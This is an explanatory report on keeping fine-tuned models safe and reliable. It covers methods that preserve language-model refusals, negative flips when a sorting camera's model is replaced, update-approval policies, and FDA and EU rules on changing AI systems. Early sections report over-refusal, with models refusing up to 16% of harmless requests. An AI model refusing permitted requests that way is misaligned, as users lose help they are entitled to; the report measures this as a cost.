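Dark Experience Replay kept compliance with harmful requests low, but the model refused up to 16% of harmless requests. Some of these refusals may come from the original safety training, which replay is meant to preserve. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show how many refusals replay added.

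LwF seems to have the best balance, but its results need checking. Its harmful compliance is the same to the decimal as with harmless data on all three tasks, which is unlikely for separate training runs and may be a copying error. With 20% harmful examples in the mathematics data, LwF's harmful compliance rose to 55.6%. Dark Experience Replay's was still 4.8% with 30% harmful examples. A-GEM's had already reached 7% to 17% at the original 10%, probably because the harmful examples conflict directly with the stored refusals.

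Alssum and colleagues conclude that Dark Experience Replay outperforms the existing defences. It is certainly among the best, but one of those defences, Lisa, had lower harmful compliance on two of the three tasks. The models they tested are also old, as Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the other two in 2024. The researchers did the safety training themselves and kept it fairly light, so a commercial model might lose more or less of its safety behaviour.

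### Which refusals to add

Replaying safety examples works even with few examples. In Alssum and colleagues' mathematics test with 10% harmful data, cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked at which examples are worth adding.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions and added examples from a pool of 2,483. A classifier sorted the pool into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. The researchers first compared the types by adding 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests worked best. They also had a language model label each example with the kinds of harm involved, such as violence or fraud. One of their best methods picked refusals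 evenly from all these kinds of harm.

The table compares it with random picks from the whole pool. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the last two columns show how often requests designed to get around the safety training succeeded.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attacks, random | Attacks, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
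| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and about 58% of attacks succeeded. Selecting safety examples instead of picking them at random helps most at around 150 examples, but adding more examples helps more than selecting them well. For instance, 250 random examples gave a lower harm score than 150 selected ones.

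Adding too many safety examples can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Pham and colleagues tested this with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Models refused noticeably more of these questions as the number of safety examples grew, while each increase reduced harm by less. A developer should therefore add the examples in steps, test harmful and harmless requests each time, and stop when the model complies with acceptably few harmful ones.

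Adding 150 safety examples requires little extra training, since they are only 0.75% of the data. The abstract reports a 41% reduction with 0.05% more data, but that percentage appears to be ten times too small, because the result matches a run with 100 examples, or 0.5%. Safety examples can also be cheap to prepare. In a side experiment, a commercial language model rewrote about 3,000 harmful answers as refusals for roughly 70 cents.

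Selected examples also beat random ones on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. But the study includes no harm score from before fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether the method preserved old refusals or taught new ones. The difference hardly matters to a customer who only wants a safe model, though it matters for the claim that the method prevents forgetting.

### Leaving out the examples that do most damage

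A customer may have no safety examples at all. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, therefore select from the new data instead. They measure how strongly each example pulls on the weights, using the length of its gradient:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
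2. Compute the gradient length of each remaining example.
3. Train only on the examples closest to the median length, a fifth of the original batch.

This study also includes newer models and reports their compliance rates before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B initially complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 3.2%. The researchers then trained both models on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless instructions in the Dolly collection. When they chose the instructions at random, harmful compliance rose to 12.7% for Qwen and 9.8% for Llama. It rose to 18.4% and 15.1% when they chose those with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% and 4.9% when they chose those with medium gradients.

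The harmful examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for the medium group, and weren't about dangerous subjects. Safety-trained models tend to give long answers, so a one-word target produces a large gradient. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples push the model back towards its state before safety training, when it had learned only from a large collection of text. Consistent with this, they found that models trained on the examples with the largest gradients ended up closer to that earlier state. Simply shrinking the large gradients helped little, which suggests that the content of these examples matters as well as the size of the step.

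Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because in Alssum and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on the task with the shortest answers, sorting film reviews, did the least damage to safety. This may be because a model trained this way also gives one-word answers to harmful requests, which a judge would count as safe.

In the main test, three models were fine-tuned on Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with, averaged over the stages. O-LoRA trains a separate set of small added matrices for each task and keeps the sets from interfering with one another.

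| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

So the problem persists in models from 2024 and 2025, and it can build up over several rounds. Training on less data explains some of the improvement, as the random fifth shows, but selection adds substantially to it. The lead over O-LoRA is less certain because the results varied greatly between stages (the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 was 17 points with medium gradients and 28 with O-LoRA). Bach and colleagues say that EWC made Llama 3.1 less safe, which is true on a second collection of attacks (31.0% harmful compliance, compared with 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning) but not in the results above.

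On Llama 3.1, average scores on the new tasks were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, and on the two Qwen models they were higher. Choosing the shortest gradients was safer still, but lowered these scores by one or two points. The method adds about 50% to training time, while O-LoRA adds only 3%. The reported tests didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

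### Learning from the model's own answers

Another way to limit forgetting is on-policy training, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to improve them using a reward or feedback from a teacher. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, instead trains the model to reproduce answers written by someone else.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, an on-policy method. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, and in reinforcement learning they rewarded only correct answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning barely changed performance on six general benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially. They saw the same difference in a robot model that learned to pick up a can.

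Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers moved on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the new model π, averaged over the new task's questions:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A 60% of the time, B 20%, and a wrong answer 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and might end at 72%, 24% and 4%. If supervised fine-tuning uses only examples with answer B, the model might end at 2%, 94% and 4%. Both models are right 96% of the time, but the divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one is 0.18 for reinforcement learning and 2.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

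In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained only 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC. In the language models, the curve based on divergence explained 71%. The training algorithm didn't seem to matter. A model trained with supervision on the correct answers closest to the original model's answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

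#### A teacher with the answer in front of it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks don't have. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for cases where the developer has only example answers. The same model plays two roles:

1. As the student, it answers a question without help.
2. As the teacher, it sees the question and an example answer, and computes how likely it would be to write each next token of the student's response.
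3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher solved all the tool-use problems, while the model without examples solved 42%. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the supervised fine-tuned model did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When the model learned tool use, chemistry and medicine in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but quickly lost them with supervised fine-tuning. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with supervised fine-tuning.

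The method needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with three billion parameters, but four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long and needed 2.5 times the computation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

Later work supports the general idea. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that supervised training on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting than on-policy training with the same kind of teacher. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. When old correct answers conflict with the new task, supervised fine-tuning drives their probability towards zero, whereas self-distillation can keep them.

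Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, reduced the remaining forgetting by moving the student only part of the way towards the teacher. For a student distribution P and a teacher distribution T, the target is

Q(v) ∝ P(v)^(1−λ) · T(v)^λ

SDFT corresponds to λ = 1. If the student gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 90%, λ = 0.5 sets the target at 50%. The method instead chooses λ separately for each token and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. With this method, 73% of retention scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

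It's unclear whether on-policy training preserves refusals. The benchmarks in both studies by Shenfeld's group test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, programming and following instructions, but not how models respond to harmful requests. Staying close to the original model should help, but the divergence is measured on the new task, where harmful requests may never appear. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also say they don't know whether their finding holds for the largest models. A company that uses SDFT still has to test refusals directly.

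### How far deployed models learn from use

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from around the beginning of 2026, reports that the weights of leading language models are frozen once the models are in use. In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues also described deployed systems as static. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Companies could in principle train a model continuously on its conversations instead.

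Ordinary conversations therefore didn't erode the safety training stored in those weights. The risk came from deliberate fine-tuning, which some providers offer to customers. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets customers adapt Gemini models by training small added matrices. According to Transformer, frozen weights have an advantage, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every user's feedback.

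## Deciding whether an update may replace the old model

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still cause mistakes the old model didn't make. So the sorting plant should compare the two versions object by object before it replaces its camera's model.

### Counting the new mistakes

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure how often this happens with the negative flip rate:

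NFR = (cases that only the old model got right) / (all test cases)

A positive flip is the reverse, a case that only the new model gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative one, so accuracy can change little even when there are many flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on ImageNet from different random weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would turn about 5% of the answers from right to wrong without improving accuracy.

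Suppose the plant tests two versions of its camera on 1,000 photographs of old materials:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 800 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, with a negative flip rate of 5%, or 50 flips in 1,000 test examples. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, we would expect 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.13, or about 111, negative flips. Yan and colleagues call the ratio of actual to expected flips, here 45%, the relative negative flip rate. It allows a fairer comparison between models that differ in accuracy.

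The two-point gain could still be luck. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, ignores the 880 photographs on which both versions were right or both were wrong. It asks whether the other 120 are split more unevenly than chance would explain:

χ² = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 400 / 120 = 3.33

If the versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The versions may still differ, since the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points. The plant can be fairly sure that the new version isn't a full point worse overall, but not that it is better.

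With 30 positive and 10 negative flips, the gain would still be two points, but χ² would be 10 and p about 0.002. The same gain is easier to confirm when there are fewer flips in both directions.

Photographs of the newest materials don't belong in this test. The old camera can't recognise plastic bottles, so every bottle the updated camera recognises counts as a positive flip. If the plant added 400 photographs of new materials and the updated camera recognised 360 of them, the count would become 430 to 50. The result would look overwhelming even though nothing had changed for glass or batteries.

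### Why people notice the 50

Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, point out that people who work with a model learn when they can trust it. A driver, for example, learns when a car's autopilot is safe to use, and an over-the-air update can make that knowledge wrong. The owner of a photo collection gets little comfort from better average accuracy if a search that used to work now fails.

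At the plant, a worker may have stopped checking large square batteries because the camera always caught them. If some of the 50 negative flips are large square batteries, nobody is watching for them. The 70 corrections help less than they seem to, since the worker may have been checking those objects anyway. Other machines can also depend on the old model's behaviour. Yan and colleagues say that companies seldom update their classifiers because doing so risks breaking later processing steps.

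Träuble and colleagues turn this imbalance into a rule for accepting a changed answer. If a negative flip does c times as much harm as a positive flip does good, the system should accept the new answer only if

P(new answer is correct) / P(old answer is correct) > c

They estimate the two probabilities from the models' confusion matrices, so the rule needs no label for the object itself. Suppose the old version labels 80% of batteries and 20% of tin cans as batteries, while the new version labels 10% of batteries and 90% of cans as metal. For an object that the old version calls a battery and the new one calls metal, the ratio is

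(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.10) = 2.25

if batteries and cans are equally common. Metal is the likelier answer, but with c = 10 the object still goes into the battery bin. The calculation assumes that the two versions err independently once the true class is known, which Träuble and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to hold exactly. They designed the rule for stored labels, such as the tags in a photo library, and a plant would have to run both versions on every object to use it.

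### Training a compatible successor

Yan and colleagues' remedy, positive-congruent training, changes how the new model learns. It adds a distillation term that pulls harder on the images the old model got right:

L = cross-entropy + λ · average of wᵢ · ½ ‖z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)‖²

Here z stands for the logits, and the weight wᵢ is α + β if the old model classified image i correctly and α otherwise. With their usual settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the pull is six times as strong on images the old model classified correctly. They call this focal distillation. The table shows the results of training the same kind of network twice on the same ImageNet classes.

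| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Distillation only where the old model was right | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Ensembles had the fewest flips, but running 16 networks for every object would be too slow for most plants. Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips with almost no loss of accuracy.

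Distillation helped much less when the update added classes. With an old model that knew 500 classes and a new one that knew 1,000, the negative flip rate on the original 500 fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%. A likely reason is that distillation doesn't stop a new class from outscoring the old ones. The new model had trained on all the old and new data, so even joint training doesn't prevent negative flips.

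The plant can't rely on its confidence threshold to catch these cases. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but their uncertainty overlapped too much with that of other images to separate the two groups.

#### Mixing the old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, leave the training alone and mix the two models afterwards:

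θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

If a weight moved from 0.2 to 0.6 during the update, α = 0.25 moves it back to 0.5. Mixing the weights this way works only if the new model started training from the old model's weights. When Schumann and colleagues started from the original pretrained network instead, the new weights ended up three times as far from the old ones, and mixtures of the two performed badly.

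They tested the method on a language model that sorts requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE), questions to a bank (Banking77) and news articles (AG News). Each table cell gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate, both in per cent. All versions trained on both the old and new data.

| Data set | Old + new classes | Retrained from the pretrained network | Continued from the old model | Interpolated |
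|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 47 + 13 | 83.9 / 3.2 | 83.8 / 2.4 | 83.2 / 1.4 |
| Banking77 | 70 + 7 | 86.5 / 2.8 | 86.3 / 1.8 | 86.0 / 1.0 |
| AG News | 3 + 1 | 87.9 / 3.5 | 87.9 / 4.2 | 87.6 / 3.6 |

Interpolation more than halved the negative flips on the first two data sets, with a small loss of accuracy, but didn't beat plain retraining on AG News. The rates also understate how often flips occur in old classes, because the test sets include new classes, for which negative flips are impossible. A quarter of the AG News test articles belong to the new class, so a rate of 3.6% overall is 4.8% among articles from old classes.

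The developer can adjust α in minutes after training, and the mixed model runs as fast as either original. But α can't be large when classes are added. Once the old weights dominate, accuracy on the new classes quickly drops to zero, since the old model never learned them. Averaging four new models before mixing lowered the flip rate further, to 1.1% on MASSIVE and 0.6% on Banking77, but required four times as much training.

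#### Flips in robustness

A new version can also lose resistance to attacks that failed against the old one. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. It occurs when an attack, run separately on each model, finds a harmful alteration of an image for the new model but not for the old one.

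Using seven published CIFAR-10 models that were trained to resist attacks, they found robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of images even when the replacement was more robust on average. Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the more robust replacement, f_src, and fine-tunes it on altered images x′ with the loss

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β · [old model right on x′] · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

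The bracket is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 otherwise, D is the squared distance between logits, and the three coefficients add up to one. The new model therefore stays near its more robust starting point on every input, and also near the old model on inputs that the old model classified correctly under attack.

The table shows average changes over ten replacements, in percentage points, compared with simply installing the new model. Negative numbers are improvements.

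| Method | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.1 |
| The same with adversarial training | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| RCAT | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

RCAT's gain in the last column is tiny, at fewer than four of the 2,000 test images, and robustness flips increased in three of the ten replacements. The top row is more useful because it shows that training for compatibility on clean images can greatly reduce robustness. In one replacement, this training raised robustness negative flips from 5% to 40%. All the models in this study covered the same ten classes, so it provides no direct evidence about adding new ones.

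### Small losses that add up

The plant makes this decision at every update. If each version may be one point worse than the last, ten updates can take accuracy from 90% to 80% even though every version passed its test. Drug researchers call the same problem bio-creep. A new drug may only need to be shown non-inferior, meaning no worse than an existing drug by more than a set margin, and the existing drug may have entered the market in the same way.

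A proper statistical test with a one-point margin would rarely pass a version that is exactly one point worse. If the test set is large, though, it will usually pass a version that is half a point worse, and ten such updates add up to a five-point loss.

Chance adds to the problem. At the 5% level, a test wrongly approves a version at the limit one time in twenty. Over ten independent tests of such versions, the chance of at least one false approval is

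1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Testing each version at the 0.5% level would lower this to about 5%, but the plant would then need more photographs to confirm a real improvement.

#### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated what happens when software approves its own updates under fixed rules. Their models distinguished sick from healthy patients. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and improved at least one of them. They compared six policies:

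- Fixed keeps the original version forever.
- Blind approves every update.
- Baseline tests each update against the original version.
- Reset tests each update against the version in use.
- BAC, short for bad approval count, tests each update against every version approved so far and limits the total number of errors.
- BABR, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, works like BAC but permits more testing after a version has proved better than earlier ones.

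BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals, which had to stay below 0.2 within any 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Each new test uses up part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. BAC compares the new version with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so that comparing with many versions doesn't use up extra budget.

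The table shows sensitivity in per cent. In the first simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, each proposal was four points better than the version in use.

| Policy | Slow decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Large improvements, average over time |
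|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Reset suffered from bio-creep in the first simulation. It approved about nine updates, and the model ended up about seven points worse on both measures. Baseline, which compares updates with the original model, prevented this but failed in the second simulation. Once the model had improved, the original was too low a standard, and Baseline made up to 6.3 bad approvals on average within a single window. Only BAC and BABR kept errors under control in both simulations.

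In the third simulation, BAC approved about four versions, counting the original, compared with 19 under Blind. Every policy that allowed updates still ended near 80% sensitivity, so the strict policies mostly delayed improvements rather than preventing them, though the delay matters for patients whose disease the older version missed. (The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final models under Reset and BABR, but the results it reports show none.)

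This control can't last indefinitely. If spent budget never returns, the policy eventually stops approving updates, and if it does return, errors can accumulate over many windows. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. For a plant, a good time for this review would be when it trains a model jointly on all its photographs.

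#### When the data keep changing

The guarantees also assume that a version that is better now will stay better. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time and included updates that were worse on average but looked better at times. BAC approved some of these updates when they looked better and ended at 63% sensitivity, while keeping the original model would have given 77%.

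Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore proposed a system that also learns how cautious to be. It considers many approval strategies, from very slow to very quick, and gives each a weight that depends on its past losses:

weight ∝ exp(−η · total loss so far)

With η = 1, a strategy gets 2.7 times the weight of one whose total loss is one unit higher. The system can use a weighted mixture of several versions, or abstain and pass the case to a person.

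Because abstaining has a fixed loss δ, the expected average loss is guaranteed to stay below δ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin, if the data don't change too much from one round to the next. For example, if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, a check by a worker as 0.2, and the margin is 0.05, the average loss per object should stay below 0.25, however bad the proposed updates are. In simulations and on real data, the system abstained more often when performance kept dropping and approved improvements quickly when conditions were stable.

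The bound applies to an average over all objects and rounds, so it could hold even if the system did badly on batteries for a month. The method also needs correct labels for a fresh batch of cases after every round, and someone has to decide in advance how fast the data might change. At the plant, it would be safe only if the worker had time for all the objects the system passed on.

### Tests before the new version takes over

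The plant should write down its conditions before it trains the update, because a limit is easy to relax once the result is known. The most important condition is a minimum detection rate for batteries, which the update must meet however much it improves on other materials. If the camera has to find at least 90% of batteries, it should recognise about 280 (93%) in 300 test photographs, because a camera whose true rate was exactly 90% would do that well less than 5% of the time.

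Each of the other old materials needs two limits, one on the loss since the latest version and one on the total loss since the first version that knew the material. The plant can allow for the part of the total loss that would also occur under joint training, but only once, not at every update. If an update would exceed the total limit, the plant should retrain the model on the data for all materials.

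These comparisons need two sets of photographs. A fixed set makes versions comparable over the years. But whenever the developer picks the version that scores best on it, the choice favours models that happen to suit those photographs. The second set should therefore contain only photographs taken since the last update, and the people who train the model shouldn't see them before the test. Feng and colleagues' policies likewise rely on newly collected data. If the new version does well on the fixed set and badly on the fresh one, the plant should run the old version on the fresh photographs too. If both do badly, the waste or the lighting has probably changed.

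A new version that passes can then run on the real belt alongside the old one, which still controls the sorting. The plant trains a copy, so the stability gap never affects the belt. To count flips, a worker only has to label the objects on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 6% of 10,000 objects, that is 600 labels. Nearly all objects made of the newest materials will be among the disagreements, and labelling a sample of those is enough. But the worker should check every object that the old version calls a battery and the new one doesn't. The worker should also label a small random sample of the objects on which the versions agree, because both can make the same mistake.

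### Release, rollback and late labels

The new version should run on one belt before it takes over the others. The number of batteries it handles in this first stage matters more than the number of days. If the belt carries 20 batteries a day and the plant wants to see how the camera handles 300, the stage takes about two weeks.

During this time, the plant must be able to return to the old version within minutes. It needs to keep the old weights with their class list, temperature and rejection threshold, and to test the switch before it is urgently needed. In class-incremental learning, a rollback also removes the newest classes. After a return from update 3 to update 2, the camera would sort plastic and textiles into the wrong bins, so the plant has to plan for someone to pick them out by hand.

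Deciding when to roll back is difficult if the true labels come late. The plant may learn of a missed battery only when a customer opens a bale of metal weeks later. Labels can take even longer in medicine. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer, developed by GRAIL, for which the true label is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. The test result may also change what doctors and patients do, which may make the test's true accuracy impossible to measure.

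Until labels arrive, the plant can monitor the predictions. If the share of objects that the camera classifies as batteries falls from 2% to 1.2% on the day of the release, while deliveries still come from the same towns, the plant should switch back to the old version first and look for the reason afterwards. Average confidence, the share of rejected objects and the rate of disagreement with the old version can also give early warning. None of these measures accuracy, though. If the camera misclassified as many cans as batteries as it did batteries as cans, the shares wouldn't change.

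The plant therefore also needs regular spot checks on randomly chosen objects. Labels from the worker who checks low-confidence objects can't replace these spot checks, because those labels leave out the model's confident mistakes. If 2% of objects are batteries, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten, so it makes sense to also search part of the metal bin, where missed batteries are most likely to be.

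Each stored prediction should include its date and the model version that made it, so that a late label counts for or against the version that made the prediction. Otherwise, if a battery that the December version missed turns up in March, the plant might roll back February's update by mistake.

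## What regulators require of systems that change after approval

The sorting plant can install an update as soon as it passes the plant's own tests. A company that sells diagnostic software also needs approval from a regulator, and that approval applies to the product the regulator assessed. The United States and the European Union both let the company describe future changes in its original application and make them later without a new review. This arrangement suits retraining on more data of the same kind, but it is much less clear that it suits adding a new class.

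Suppose a company sells a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "pneumonia", and later wants to add tuberculosis.

### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States. A manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

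The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's page for the 2025 edition lists the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the new edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a submission. The guidance isn't binding, although the 2022 law is. In the 2024 edition, the three parts are as follows:

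1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Raise sensitivity for pneumonia from 92% to 95% by retraining on new X-rays" would fit, while "improve the model" would not. The description also gives the expected frequency of updates, and states whether the software installs them automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.
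2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

Most of the protection for patients comes from the protocol, because it fixes the pass marks before anyone knows the results. The test data must stay separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from several other sites. If the manufacturer plans to use the same test set repeatedly, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will avoid learning too much about that set. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether it has a plan for returning to an earlier version of the system.

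The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, comparing with only one of the two failed in some conditions. For example, comparing with only the latest version allowed bio-creep. The manufacturer also has to check every aspect of performance the change could affect, even if the change was meant to improve something else. For a classifier, that includes accuracy on every old class.

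Suppose the plan allows sensitivity for pneumonia to fall at most two percentage points below the original 92%. A retrained version detects 915 of 1,000 pneumonia cases, or 91.5%. If we treat the original figure as exact, the lower one-sided 95% confidence limit is just above 90%, so the version passes. If it had detected 183 of 200 cases, its sensitivity would have been the same, but the limit would have been about 88% and the version would have failed.

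A version that misses its pass mark can't be released under the plan. The manufacturer has to record the failure, and may repeat the test only if it traces the cause to something unrelated to the plan.

#### Changes that fall outside a plan

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also believes that planned changes should generally keep a device within its indications for use, which state the disease or condition the device is for and the patients it serves. The agency says most changes to the indications would be difficult to judge in advance, but a plan might cover some, such as use with one additional device.

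One of the guidance's examples closely resembles adding a class. A manufacturer has software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, with an approved plan to improve its sensitivity and support more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same image database to train the model to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it.

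The same can happen when retraining produces an unplanned ability. In another example, a patient monitor learns to predict that a patient will become unstable, whereas the earlier version could only detect instability when it began. The manufacturer must file a new submission before advertising the prediction.

A change that is in the plan also requires a new submission if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. The guidance describes a ventilator program whose manufacturer had to establish the correct answers by a different method than the one it had promised. Selling a device after departing from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction.

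The guidance gives only hypothetical examples, but the FDA has reviewed real submissions with such plans, mostly for machine-learning devices. A hospital can check a device's public summary to see what its plan covers. The FDA recommends that this summary include the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates.

A manufacturer can also get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older product has a plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use a changed version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission, so the standard for new products doesn't change with every update.

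### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of products, or safety components of products, that fall under certain EU safety laws and need an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The second consists of systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment and education. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

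The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, examines what happens after a change in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it has one of two effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

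Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning after release, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

It is doubtful whether adding a class counts as continued learning in this sense. *Recital 128* of the act describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A company that trains a new version in its laboratory with another possible diagnosis isn't obviously doing that. It could still rely on Article 3(23), because that definition excludes foreseen changes whether or not the system learns automatically.

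A planned change of purpose is harder to classify. CERRE reads Article 3(23) to mean that a foreseen change isn't substantial even if it modifies the purpose. But Recital 128 calls for a new assessment when the purpose changes, and its exception mentions only changes to the algorithm and its performance. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so a company can argue for CERRE's more lenient reading but can't be sure it is correct.

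#### Feedback loops and monitoring

Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining feedback loops.

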